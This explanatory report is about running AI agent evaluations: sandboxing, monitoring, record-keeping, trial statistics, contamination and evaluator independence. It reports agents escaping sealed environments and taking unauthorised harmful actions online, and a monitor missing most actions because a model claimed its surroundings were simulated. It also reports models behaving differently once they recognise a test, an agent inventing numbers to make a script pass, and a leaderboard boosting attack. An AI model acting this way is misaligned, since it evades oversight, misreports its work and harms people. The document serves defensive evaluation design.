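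In September, Anthropic added a fourth case that its first search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. Both explanations can be right. A properly closed network would probably have prevented all four incidents, but an operator can't rely on an agent to stop when the network is open. Even the research model may have stopped by luck, because when Anthropic reran it from that point, it usually carried on.

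Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices it now asks of outside testers who run cybersecurity tests on unreleased models without the usual safeguards:

- Block the internet by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, before the real test begins.
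- Confirm that each task has a solution, because agents with impossible tasks tend to look for other ways through.
- State what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), not as a claim about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop the run if it goes out of bounds.

The incidents show why one layer isn't enough. Checking the network would have caught Anthropic's misconfiguration, but OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Checking for an open connection also wouldn't have helped when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, because the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet access on purpose.

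Monitors can fail as well. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would not have worked for the internal research model, whose actions looked unremarkable until it wrote about the harm it had caused. A service should probably run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't.

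Tests outside cybersecurity also need these precautions. Anthropic gave its models simulated jobs in ordinary software and data engineering that they could not finish without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. The situations were artificial, but a broken copy of Task A could create a similar one by accident.

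An agent that stays on its developer's server may also have its own internet connection, which the operator of an evaluation service can't close. Anthropic didn't face this problem in these tests. For dangerous tasks, the operator would have to insist on hosting the agent, even if it received fewer entries as a result.

### What a sealed environment costs

Isolation and repeatability usually go together, since a sealed environment doesn't change unless the operator changes it, but realism conflicts with both. Task A loses little realism in a sealed container if the operator supplies the packages and documentation a programmer would need. Each trial should have its own copy of the service that supplies these, given what OpenAI's agents did with a shared one.

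Task B loses much more, because searching for sources is a large part of market research and a saved collection of pages tests only some of that skill. Anthropic called in July for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks, which suggests there is no accepted answer. A reasonable compromise would be to compare agents on saved pages and run a smaller set of closely monitored trials on the live web. If agents that do well on the saved pages also do well on the live web, the operator could put more trust in the saved-page results.

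### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that an unrealistic environment is a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic called this an "urgent sign" that it needed more realistic scenarios. A model could behave well because it is being tested, and differently afterwards.

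Later models still do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra. Such signs are hard to count because evaluators mostly see what a model writes down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo warned that the lower figure could mean either that GPT-5.6 Sol was less aware of being tested or that its awareness was harder to see.

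This makes good results difficult to interpret. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. GPT-6 Astra may behave better, or it may have recognised the kind of test it was in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on test awareness.

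Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Anthropic simulated the exercises in which its incidents had happened and ran the simulation 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every one of those runs, the model had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way, so Anthropic can't say how often the models would do this if they believed that real people would suffer.

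This probably matters little for Task A, because an agent that knows it is being tested still has to repair the function. It matters more when the service reports on an agent's conduct, such as whether it respects limits. It could also affect Task B if the agent suspects that a grader is reading and writes to please the grader instead of the client.

Greater realism should help, but it can't solve the problem alone. During the real incident, the systems Mythos 5 reached showed a correct date in 2026, which the model treated as proof that they were staged. Anthropic suspects that models may tend to conclude this because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

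Evaluators can learn more by changing the evidence the model sees and checking whether its actions change. Anthropic did this by restarting the models partway through the incident transcripts. Opus 4.7 continued its attack much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm as the clues grew stronger, but it stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

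## What must be recorded, and how many trials a score needs

An evaluation service might report that an agent repaired 60% of 100 bugs in March and 66% in June. The agent may have improved, but the company hosting its model may also have swapped in a different one in April, or the agent may have been luckier in June. Good records help to rule out a model change, and enough trials help to rule out luck.

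### What a record must contain

To check or repeat a result, an outsider needs to know everything that could have changed it. For a trial of Task A, the leap-day bug, the record should include at least these items:

| Item | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, hosting company, date | Two different models share one name |
| Scaffold | Version of the code, prompts and tools | A better prompt looks like a better model |
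| Task | Version of the instructions, list of tasks used | Two scores cover different tasks |
| Environment | Container template, package versions, memory and time limits | A tight limit looks like a lack of ability |
| Grader | Version of the tests, or of the judge and its rubric | A corrected test looks like progress |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, randomness, number of trials | Extra computing looks like extra skill |
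| Transcript | Every message, tool call and result, and the final state | A copied answer looks like a repair |
| Cost | Tokens (words or pieces of words), dollars, time | A very expensive agent looks practical |
| Infrastructure failures | Crashes, blocked requests, retries | A server fault counts as a wrong answer |

The model's version can be the hardest item to determine. When DeepSeek updated its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI began serving the update the same day under the old name. Kapoor and colleagues point out that results from before and after the switch aren't comparable, even though they appear to be for the same model. They also found that OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, could by default send one request to a host that stored the model's numbers in 4 bits and the next to a host that used 8. Using fewer bits saves memory but can change the answers.

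The same setting can also mean different things across providers, so two agents that both run on "high" reasoning effort may do very different amounts of reasoning. The software that HAL used to translate between providers turned "high" into 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't publish what its levels mean.

An operator can't record what a provider won't disclose, but it can write down the host and the date. It could also rerun a small, fixed set of tasks every week and look for sudden changes. If a model's weights are public, the operator can avoid the problem by hosting a copy itself.

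Infrastructure failures need their own entry because they are easy to mistake for wrong answers. Providers limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. If an agent hits that limit and gives up without reporting an error, the harness marks the task as failed. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a "Portable Evaluation Record" that puts evaluator errors in a separate category, so that they don't count against the agent, and never counts an unknown outcome as a pass. Each record also carries a digest, a short code computed from its contents, so that others can detect later changes. This is one researcher's proposal, not yet an established standard, but any service could adopt the separate category. The operator should then rerun the affected trials and publish how many there were, since an agent that floods a provider with requests may be partly to blame.

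### Attempts at a common format

Published results often leave out most of these details. Evaluators have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, because they used different test software. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) uses this example to argue for a shared file format, and provides one along with a public database.

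Each record in their format has up to five parts:

- who produced the result, and whether they also developed the model
- which model they tested and how they accessed it
- the settings
- the scores, including whether a higher number is better
- optionally, the data for each task, which for agents can include every tool call

Converters translate results from three common evaluation programs, including Inspect AI. Nobody can alter a record once the database accepts it, so corrections appear as separate entries and contradictory results stay side by side. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results.

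The database also shows how much evaluators leave out. In 98% of the results, the platform that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of entries give the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Batzner and colleagues chose to accept incomplete records, which seems reasonable because a strict format would have excluded most existing results, though no format can recover settings that were never recorded.

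Detailed records can reveal faults that averages hide. Batzner and colleagues reran some tests from HELM, a well-known suite for language models, and compared their results with the official ones answer by answer. In one test, the two runs used different examples even though they followed the same recipe. In another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced actual answers. The record format still only partly covers some kinds of testing, including human preference judgments and tests with several agents.

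The format launched in February 2026. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, contributors can also send a record to Hugging Face, where the score appears on the model's page with a link to the full record. Voluntary reporting will probably stay uneven because, as Canada's industry ministry notes in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, developers, governments and independent researchers have different interests. A shared service can complete records more easily because its own harness can fill in most fields during the run.

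### What HAL found in its transcripts

Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials through HAL's harness, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web use, science and customer service, for about $40,000. Surprisingly, more reasoning effort failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But most of HAL's evaluations were single runs, so some of those 21 results may be due to chance.

They also kept the transcripts and had a language model, GPT-5, search them using a program called Docent. The main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing research papers).

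Some agents took shortcuts. In eight AssistantBench cases, an agent came across the correct answer online, in a copy of the benchmark or in a research paper, although in at least two of these it did not use it. On CORE-Bench, one agent couldn't get a script to run, so it edited the file to insert invented numbers.

Other agents made mistakes that would have been costly in real life. In a simulated airline test called TAU-bench, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Another booked business class for a customer who had asked for the cheapest economy flight. Agents that make these mistakes get a zero, the same score as agents that decline to act, though most customers would much prefer an agent that declines. A service could report harmful actions separately to show this difference.

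Those airline examples come from a flawed scaffold in the benchmark's official repository. Its prompts included sample conversations to show the model what to do, some of which came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had spent $1,000 on these trials before the log analysis exposed the leak, and they then excluded the scores. The agents did make the wrong charges, but the trials are a poor guide to how often other agents would.

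Environment faults, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package, appeared in 56% of failed tasks on AssistantBench, 44% on SciCode and 40% on CORE-Bench. The faults may not have caused all of those failures. On SciCode, 28% of the trials that at least partly succeeded also had a fault. On AssistantBench, Docent's instructions were to flag only trials that ended without a final answer, which were nearly certain to fail anyway. On CORE-Bench, getting old software to install is arguably part of the task. To find out which faults caused failures, Kapoor and colleagues would have had to restart each trial from just before the fault and correct the fault, which they couldn't afford to do.

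They checked the log reader by hand on samples of 31 to 49 flagged transcripts. It was right in 87% of cases when it flagged AssistantBench agents for breaking instructions, in 94% for a similar question on TAU-bench, and in all cases when it reported that CORE-Bench agents had verified their work. On the AssistantBench question, they also compared GPT-5 with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4. Their agreement score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

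However, the reviewers looked only at flagged transcripts, so nobody knows how many cases the reader missed. The published checks also didn't cover the reader's judgments about shortcuts or environment faults, so the 40% is a rough estimate. The leak is much more certain because anyone can open the file and compare its examples with the test. An automated reader is probably most useful for pointing people to problems they can then confirm.

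### One success or success every time

An agent may solve a task on Monday and fail the same task on Tuesday. Two measures describe this. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If every trial has the same chance of success, p, and the trials are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds in 90% of trials has a pass@8 of almost exactly 100%, but its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. If eight customers make the same request, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets a bad result.

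Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents whose users expect reliable results every time. But pass@k is useful only if somebody can recognise the success. For Task A, the library's tests can help pick out a working patch. A client who receives eight reports on the Polish market for water filters, only one of them good, still has to work out which one.

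To estimate the two measures, an operator runs n trials of a task, counts the successes c, and works out what would happen if it drew k of those trials at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With nine successes in ten trials, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%, because a random choice of eight trials leaves out the single failure one time in five. This is far from 43%, so an estimate from one task can be crude. Averaging over many tasks makes the estimate much more accurate.

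A benchmark's average score doesn't determine its pass^k. If an agent always solves 90 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 10, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. Real agents fall between this case and one where every task is equally hard. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and it solved 63.5% of tasks on an average try. If all tasks had been equally hard, its pass^5, the chance of solving a task five times out of five, would have been only 10%. It was actually 49.1%, because many of the tasks were consistently easy for it.

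Agents with the same average can also differ in consistency. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 84 game-development tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.7% and 51.6% on single attempts, but 39.4% and 34.5% when they had to succeed five times out of five. On 84 tasks, a gap of that size could be partly luck.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times. Their strictest measure is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers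 in a row.

The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the strictest measure, with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure.

A drop like this is partly arithmetic. If Astra's single-try score of 97.8% had applied equally to every question, it would have answered 16 in a row correctly only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. A user who asks again may notice the occasional errors, but not the ones the model makes every time.

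Kelly and colleagues also separated wrong answers from other failures. Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its strictest score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Harness errors affected only 5 of 58,752 trials.

These error rates don't carry over to everyday questions, because at least one model had to get each original question and variant wrong during development. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody tested whether they could answer 16 in a row. The test also gave models a single turn and no tools, so it didn't test agents. An agent takes many steps, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs that started from the same state.

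### How far off a score can be

A benchmark is a sample, like an opinion poll. If an agent tries each of M tasks once and solves a share p of them, the usual standard error is √(p(1 − p)/M). For 60% on 100 tasks, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points, so the agent's success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

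Suppose a second agent scores 70% on the same 100 tasks. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points, so the 10-point gap could easily be luck. Because both agents faced the same tasks, we can instead use a *paired comparison*, which subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task and averages the differences.

Suppose both agents solved 58 tasks, both failed 28, the second agent alone solved 12, and the first alone solved 2. The standard error of the difference is only 3.6 points, so the 10-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. Pairing works because it removes the effect of task difficulty that both agents share. It helps less when the agents succeed on different tasks. If the second agent alone had solved 30 tasks and the first alone had solved 20, the standard error would be 7 points and pairing would gain nothing.

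In Turkel and colleagues' test, each model's 95% range overlapped with every other model's, so the ranges alone separated none of the 78 pairs. Paired comparisons separated 34 pairs, 15 of which remained separated after a correction for multiple comparisons. They also showed clear differences between Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 17 tasks, 8 in favour of one model and 9 in favour of the other, although the two models' overall scores were only 0.1 points apart.

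Running each task several times reduces a different source of error. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide the variance of an average score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

variance = (B + W/N) / M

M is the number of tasks and N is the number of trials per task. B measures how much the agent's success rate differs between tasks, and W measures how much its results vary when it repeats the same task. Running more trials per task reduces only the error in the score that comes from W.

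Suppose an agent always solves 44 of 100 tasks, never solves 24, and solves the other 32 half the time. Its average is 60%. B is 0.16 and W is 0.08, so one trial per task gives a standard error of 4.9 points. Ten trials per task lower it to 4.1. More trials cannot bring it below 4.0, because the 100 tasks are still only a sample of those the operator could have chosen.

If the operator instead wants to know only how well the agent does on these 100 tasks, only the 32 uncertain tasks contribute to the standard error. It is 2.8 points with one trial of each task and 0.9 with ten. An operator that wants to predict performance on new work should therefore add tasks, while one that wants to detect a change on a fixed test can add trials. Either operator needs repeated trials to estimate pass^k.

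Agents seem to behave roughly like the one in this example. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 of them every time, solved 10 every time and had mixed results on the other 35. Variation within tasks was 34% of what the simple formula predicts, close to the one-third in the example.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly, left scores varying about as much as before. In one case, a model worked on the same bug twice, and both runs began with the same 93 tokens. One run continued with "Let me search", searched a single file, and put its patch in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole folder, and fixed the bug.

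They also calculated that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so that is 4,500 or 18,000 trials per agent.

Repeated trials can also create false confidence if an analyst counts them as separate tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison with five tasks, each repeated three times. The analysis combined the repeats into one score per task, which left five pairs to compare rather than 15. These calculations don't account for the grader's mistakes, which extra trials may repeat.

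### Why cost belongs beside the score

On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% in HAL and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The 3-point gap could be due to chance, but the cost difference is far too large to be. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a study of six agents on 300 business tasks, in which the most accurate configurations cost 4.4 to 10.8 times more than efficient alternatives that performed comparably.

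A buyer can also use the money saved on a cheaper agent to improve accuracy. If one agent costs a fifth as much as another, the buyer can run it five times for the same money and keep the best result, provided they can tell which result is best. Buyers would not see this option in a table that shows only single-try accuracy.

The cost of using an agent includes the time people spend checking its work. *READY or Not* tested agents on 750 audits of patient records, and GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right while Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. For the agent and a clinician together to reach 76%, the clinician would have to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but 29.6% with Sonnet 5, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits. Since each agent stated how confident it was, Sonnet 5's confidence was presumably a better guide to which answers needed checking.

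A service should publish token counts as well as dollars, because prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release, so an old dollar figure for it would now be far too high. With token counts, anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. The counts should list separately any tokens the provider had stored from an earlier request, since providers usually charge less for them. HAL's figures for one coding scaffold left out this discount, so they overstated its cost.

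Cost also limits how many trials a service can run. The average cost of one HAL evaluation ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench to more than $450 on Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the second test because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

Running only tasks of middling difficulty can save money. Hugging Face reports that keeping only tasks with past success rates of 30% to 70% made agent tests 2 to 3.5 times cheaper while preserving the ranking. Simple question-and-answer tests allow savings of 100 to 200 times, but agent tests save less because each remaining task still requires a long and expensive trial. A score on the shorter test isn't a success rate for the work as a whole, because the filter removes the easiest and hardest tasks. A service could use the short test to place new agents in the ranking, then spend most of its budget on repeated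 runs of the full test for agents whose scores are too close to separate.

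## Keeping tests secret and the operator independent

Running more trials can't correct a score if the agent, or the model it uses, was exposed to the test tasks or their answers beforehand. This is called *contamination*. It usually happens in training, because developers train models on text from much of the internet, which may include the test. A post on tianpan.co (2026) lists several sources, such as the benchmark's own files, research papers, and notebooks that reproduce a result and include the test questions. Some test makers add a "canary string", a unique run of characters that lets developers find the file and leave it out of the training data. According to the post, most software that removes duplicates from training data doesn't look for one.

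A higher score on old tasks than on new ones is one sign of contamination. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* cites a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones.

An agent with internet access can also find the answer during the trial. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agent's search turned up a copy of the test, with answers, on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. That would lower the score on the whole test by half a point at most, but Han and colleagues point out that a single point can change the ranking at the top. Blocking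 one site may not be enough, because papers and blogs also reprint test questions.

Developers can also tune an agent to a test without seeing its tasks, by submitting many versions and keeping the changes that seemed to improve the score.

These problems need different remedies. If the repair for the leap-day bug in Task A was in the model's training data, the operator has to use a newer bug. If the agent can find the repair online, the operator has to block the agent's internet access. If the developer has already submitted fifty versions, the operator has to limit what each new score reveals.

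### Open, sealed and rotating tests

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), a test for agents that study electricity grids, describes three ways to run the same benchmark. In the *open* regime, anyone can download the cases and the program that runs them. In the *sealed* regime, the operator hosts the scoring separately and hides the answers, the scoring code and the random seeds that generate test cases. The *stress* regime, which can be added to either, runs the same agent on varied scenarios, reworded prompts or repeated trials to see whether its results hold up.

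A service could publish a few open tasks so that developers can fix faulty connections, then base its scores on sealed ones. It could also replace some of the sealed tasks every few months. *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, a post about agents in live competitions, suggests using the drop in scores after the environment changes to estimate how much the agents had depended on the old one. But scores may also drop because the new tasks are harder, so an operator could run an older agent that nobody had tuned to the test on both sets and subtract its drop from the other agents' drops. If scores later recover, the models haven't necessarily learned anything, since people may have changed the prompts or tools.

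Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could confirm the TAU-bench leak because the file was public. They can't check whether a sealed test has wrong answers or whether its tasks match the benchmark's description. *Thoughts on Causal Isolation of AI Evaluation Benchmarks* notes that results also mean less when readers don't know what the test contains, and suggests that a trusted outside auditor could help.

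Truong and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring thresholds) and publishing its design (what it is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does). Their model is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. A service that tests market research agents could publish the industries it covers, its general grading criteria and any evidence that high-scoring reports are useful to clients. It could also release retired tasks so that outsiders could check them for errors.

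Truong and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the comparison with the SAT. People who sit an exam forget most of the questions, but when an agent calls a model on a company's servers, the company receives the task and can store every word.

### How a hidden test wears out

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 400 lists of random answers. Each list gets 50% right, give or take 0.8 points. The developer discards the lists that scored below 50% and combines the rest by majority vote on each question. Every remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list should score about 57%, but on 4,000 new questions it would score 50%.

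*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a boosting attack that can inflate a score by an amount that grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. In a simulation against the scoring system Kaggle used at the time, the leaderboard score improved steadily while accuracy on 8,000 other questions stayed at chance.

An honest team can do something similar by accident. If it tries fifty changes to a prompt and keeps every change that raises the score, some of those changes probably raised it by luck.

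Kaggle limited how often people could submit, rounded the scores, and used a separate hidden portion of the test for the final ranking. The separate portion protects the final ranking, but not the public leaderboard shown during the competition. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is too fine to stop the attack. Rounding would have to be coarser than about 1/√n, where n is the number of test questions, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions.

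Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, gives out less information:

1. The operator scores the new entry privately and compares it with the developer's best published score.
2. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the operator publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, the developer sees the old best score again.

Suppose the margin is one point and the published best is 60%. If a new entry scores 60.6%, the developer sees "60%", and if it scores 61.4%, the developer sees "61%". In the first case, the developer can't tell whether the entry was slightly better than the previous best or much worse, and the boosting attack needs that information. The published score also can't rise more than about a hundred times, however many entries the developer submits.

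Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3), even if developers base each entry on all the earlier results. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies this bound by only about 1.26, while it multiplies the bias from the attack on Kaggle's system by ten. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (log k / n)^(1/2), so any leaderboard can become inaccurate after enough submissions.

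The margin is hard to choose in advance, so a second version calculates it from a paired comparison of the new entry with the previous best. The new entry must win by more than one standard error of the difference. Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real entries from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest about photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the trial is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it resists manipulation comes from the proof and the simulated attack.

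The Ladder is harder to use for agents. Agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks, so the margin has to be wide. In the earlier example of two agents on the same 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference was 3.6 points, so a developer whose agent had improved by 3 points would see no change. An agent's results also vary between runs, so a developer could resubmit the same agent until it had a lucky run. Averaging several trials would reduce this problem but cost more.

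Multiple accounts weaken the Ladder too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard (2015)* found that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A service should therefore count submissions by company rather than by account, and compute its final ranking on tasks for which nobody has received feedback.

### Private submissions to Chatbot Arena

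Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models, asks which is better, and calculates each model's rating from the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many versions privately and could choose which one to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. They found no private versions from academic labs.

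Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

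LMArena rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It pointed out that the two scores for the same model were within each other's margins of error. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by as much as 100 points, because the simulation used an arbitrary spread between versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is also inconsistent about this simulation, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

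LMArena is right that the two scores don't show a real difference between the entries, but Singh and colleagues' point was that a developer can publish the higher one. The advantage this gives grows with the margin of error. In their trial the margin was about 20 points either way, which would put the best of 27 identical entries about 20 points too high on average. More votes narrow the margin, which probably explains much of the difference from LMArena's estimate.

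New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from finding the version visitors like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, and in a statement quoted by The Decoder called helping models suit millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". That is reasonable if every competitor does the same amount of testing and visitors' preferences are what a buyer cares about, but less reasonable if one company tries 27 versions and another tries one.

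LMArena had first responded that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases. Simon Willison, who blogs about software, was disappointed by this answer. He thought it did not address the paper's point that a company that sees its private scores first can use them to decide which model to release.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena (2025) instead kept private testing open to all, subject to capacity. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena marks the released model's score as "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes.

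An evaluation service with a fixed set of tasks has no such stream of new votes to correct a lucky score. Its operator would have to rerun the chosen version on new tasks before publishing a score. The operator should also publish how many versions each developer tried, even if it keeps their individual scores private.

### When neither side will hand anything over

In the 2015 white paper, the operator's main secret was the data. With commercial agents, the developer also has something to protect. It may refuse to hand over its model or scaffold because a competitor could copy them, while the operator may refuse to send out its tasks because the developer could train on them. AgentBeats has modes for different degrees of openness, but they all still require one party to trust another.

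| Arrangement | What the developer must trust | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the agent and receives the tasks | The operator grades fairly | The developer doesn't keep the tasks, swap agents or have people help |
| The operator runs the scaffold, which calls a model hosted elsewhere | The operator protects the scaffold | The model's host doesn't keep the tasks or change the model |
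| The operator runs both the scaffold and the model | The operator protects both | Very little, if the network is closed |
| A neutral host runs everything | The host protects the agent | The host protects the tasks |
| The evaluator works inside the developer's company | The evaluator keeps company secrets | The developer doesn't copy the tasks or interfere |

The third arrangement protects tasks best, and it works well for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) are public. Companies with closed models rarely agree to it, though regulators may be able to require it. In its comments on a draft European Union rule, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a provision that would let the European Commission require access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. But that power concerns evaluations of serious risks, so it would hardly help a service that ranks market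 research agents.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development, and that evaluators should have the same access as employees. Embedding evaluators suits investigations of one company's risks better than comparisons of fifty agents, because a small developer can't host a team of evaluators and conditions would vary from company to company.

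Most shared services will probably have to use the second arrangement, in which the model's host receives every task. A contract can forbid the host to keep the tasks, but the operator can't easily check that it complies. As a precaution, the operator can treat each task as a less reliable test once it has been sent, and hold back a similar set to send later. If an agent does much better on the old tasks than on the new ones, and an untuned agent doesn't, the old tasks may have leaked.

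Hanbury and colleagues suggested standard contracts covering who may use the data, when participants may withdraw or withhold results, and whether organisers may reuse submitted programs. They warned that agreements signed in other countries could be hard to enforce. A neutral host would need such contracts with both sides. It would also need a record of keeping secrets, which takes years to build.

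### Conflicts of interest and funding

A secret test requires the public to also trust its operator. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that builds and runs a private benchmark may shape it to favour its clients if it also sells consulting to the developers it ranks. Outsiders would struggle to notice because they can't see the tasks.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, proposed minimum standards in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter says that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them or have other significant business with them. It also says that evaluators should have full control over what they publish and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

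These rules still allow subtler conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how the same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. These links don't show that any particular result was biased, but Bak-Coleman argues that independence also depends on whether a reasonable outsider would trust the arrangement.

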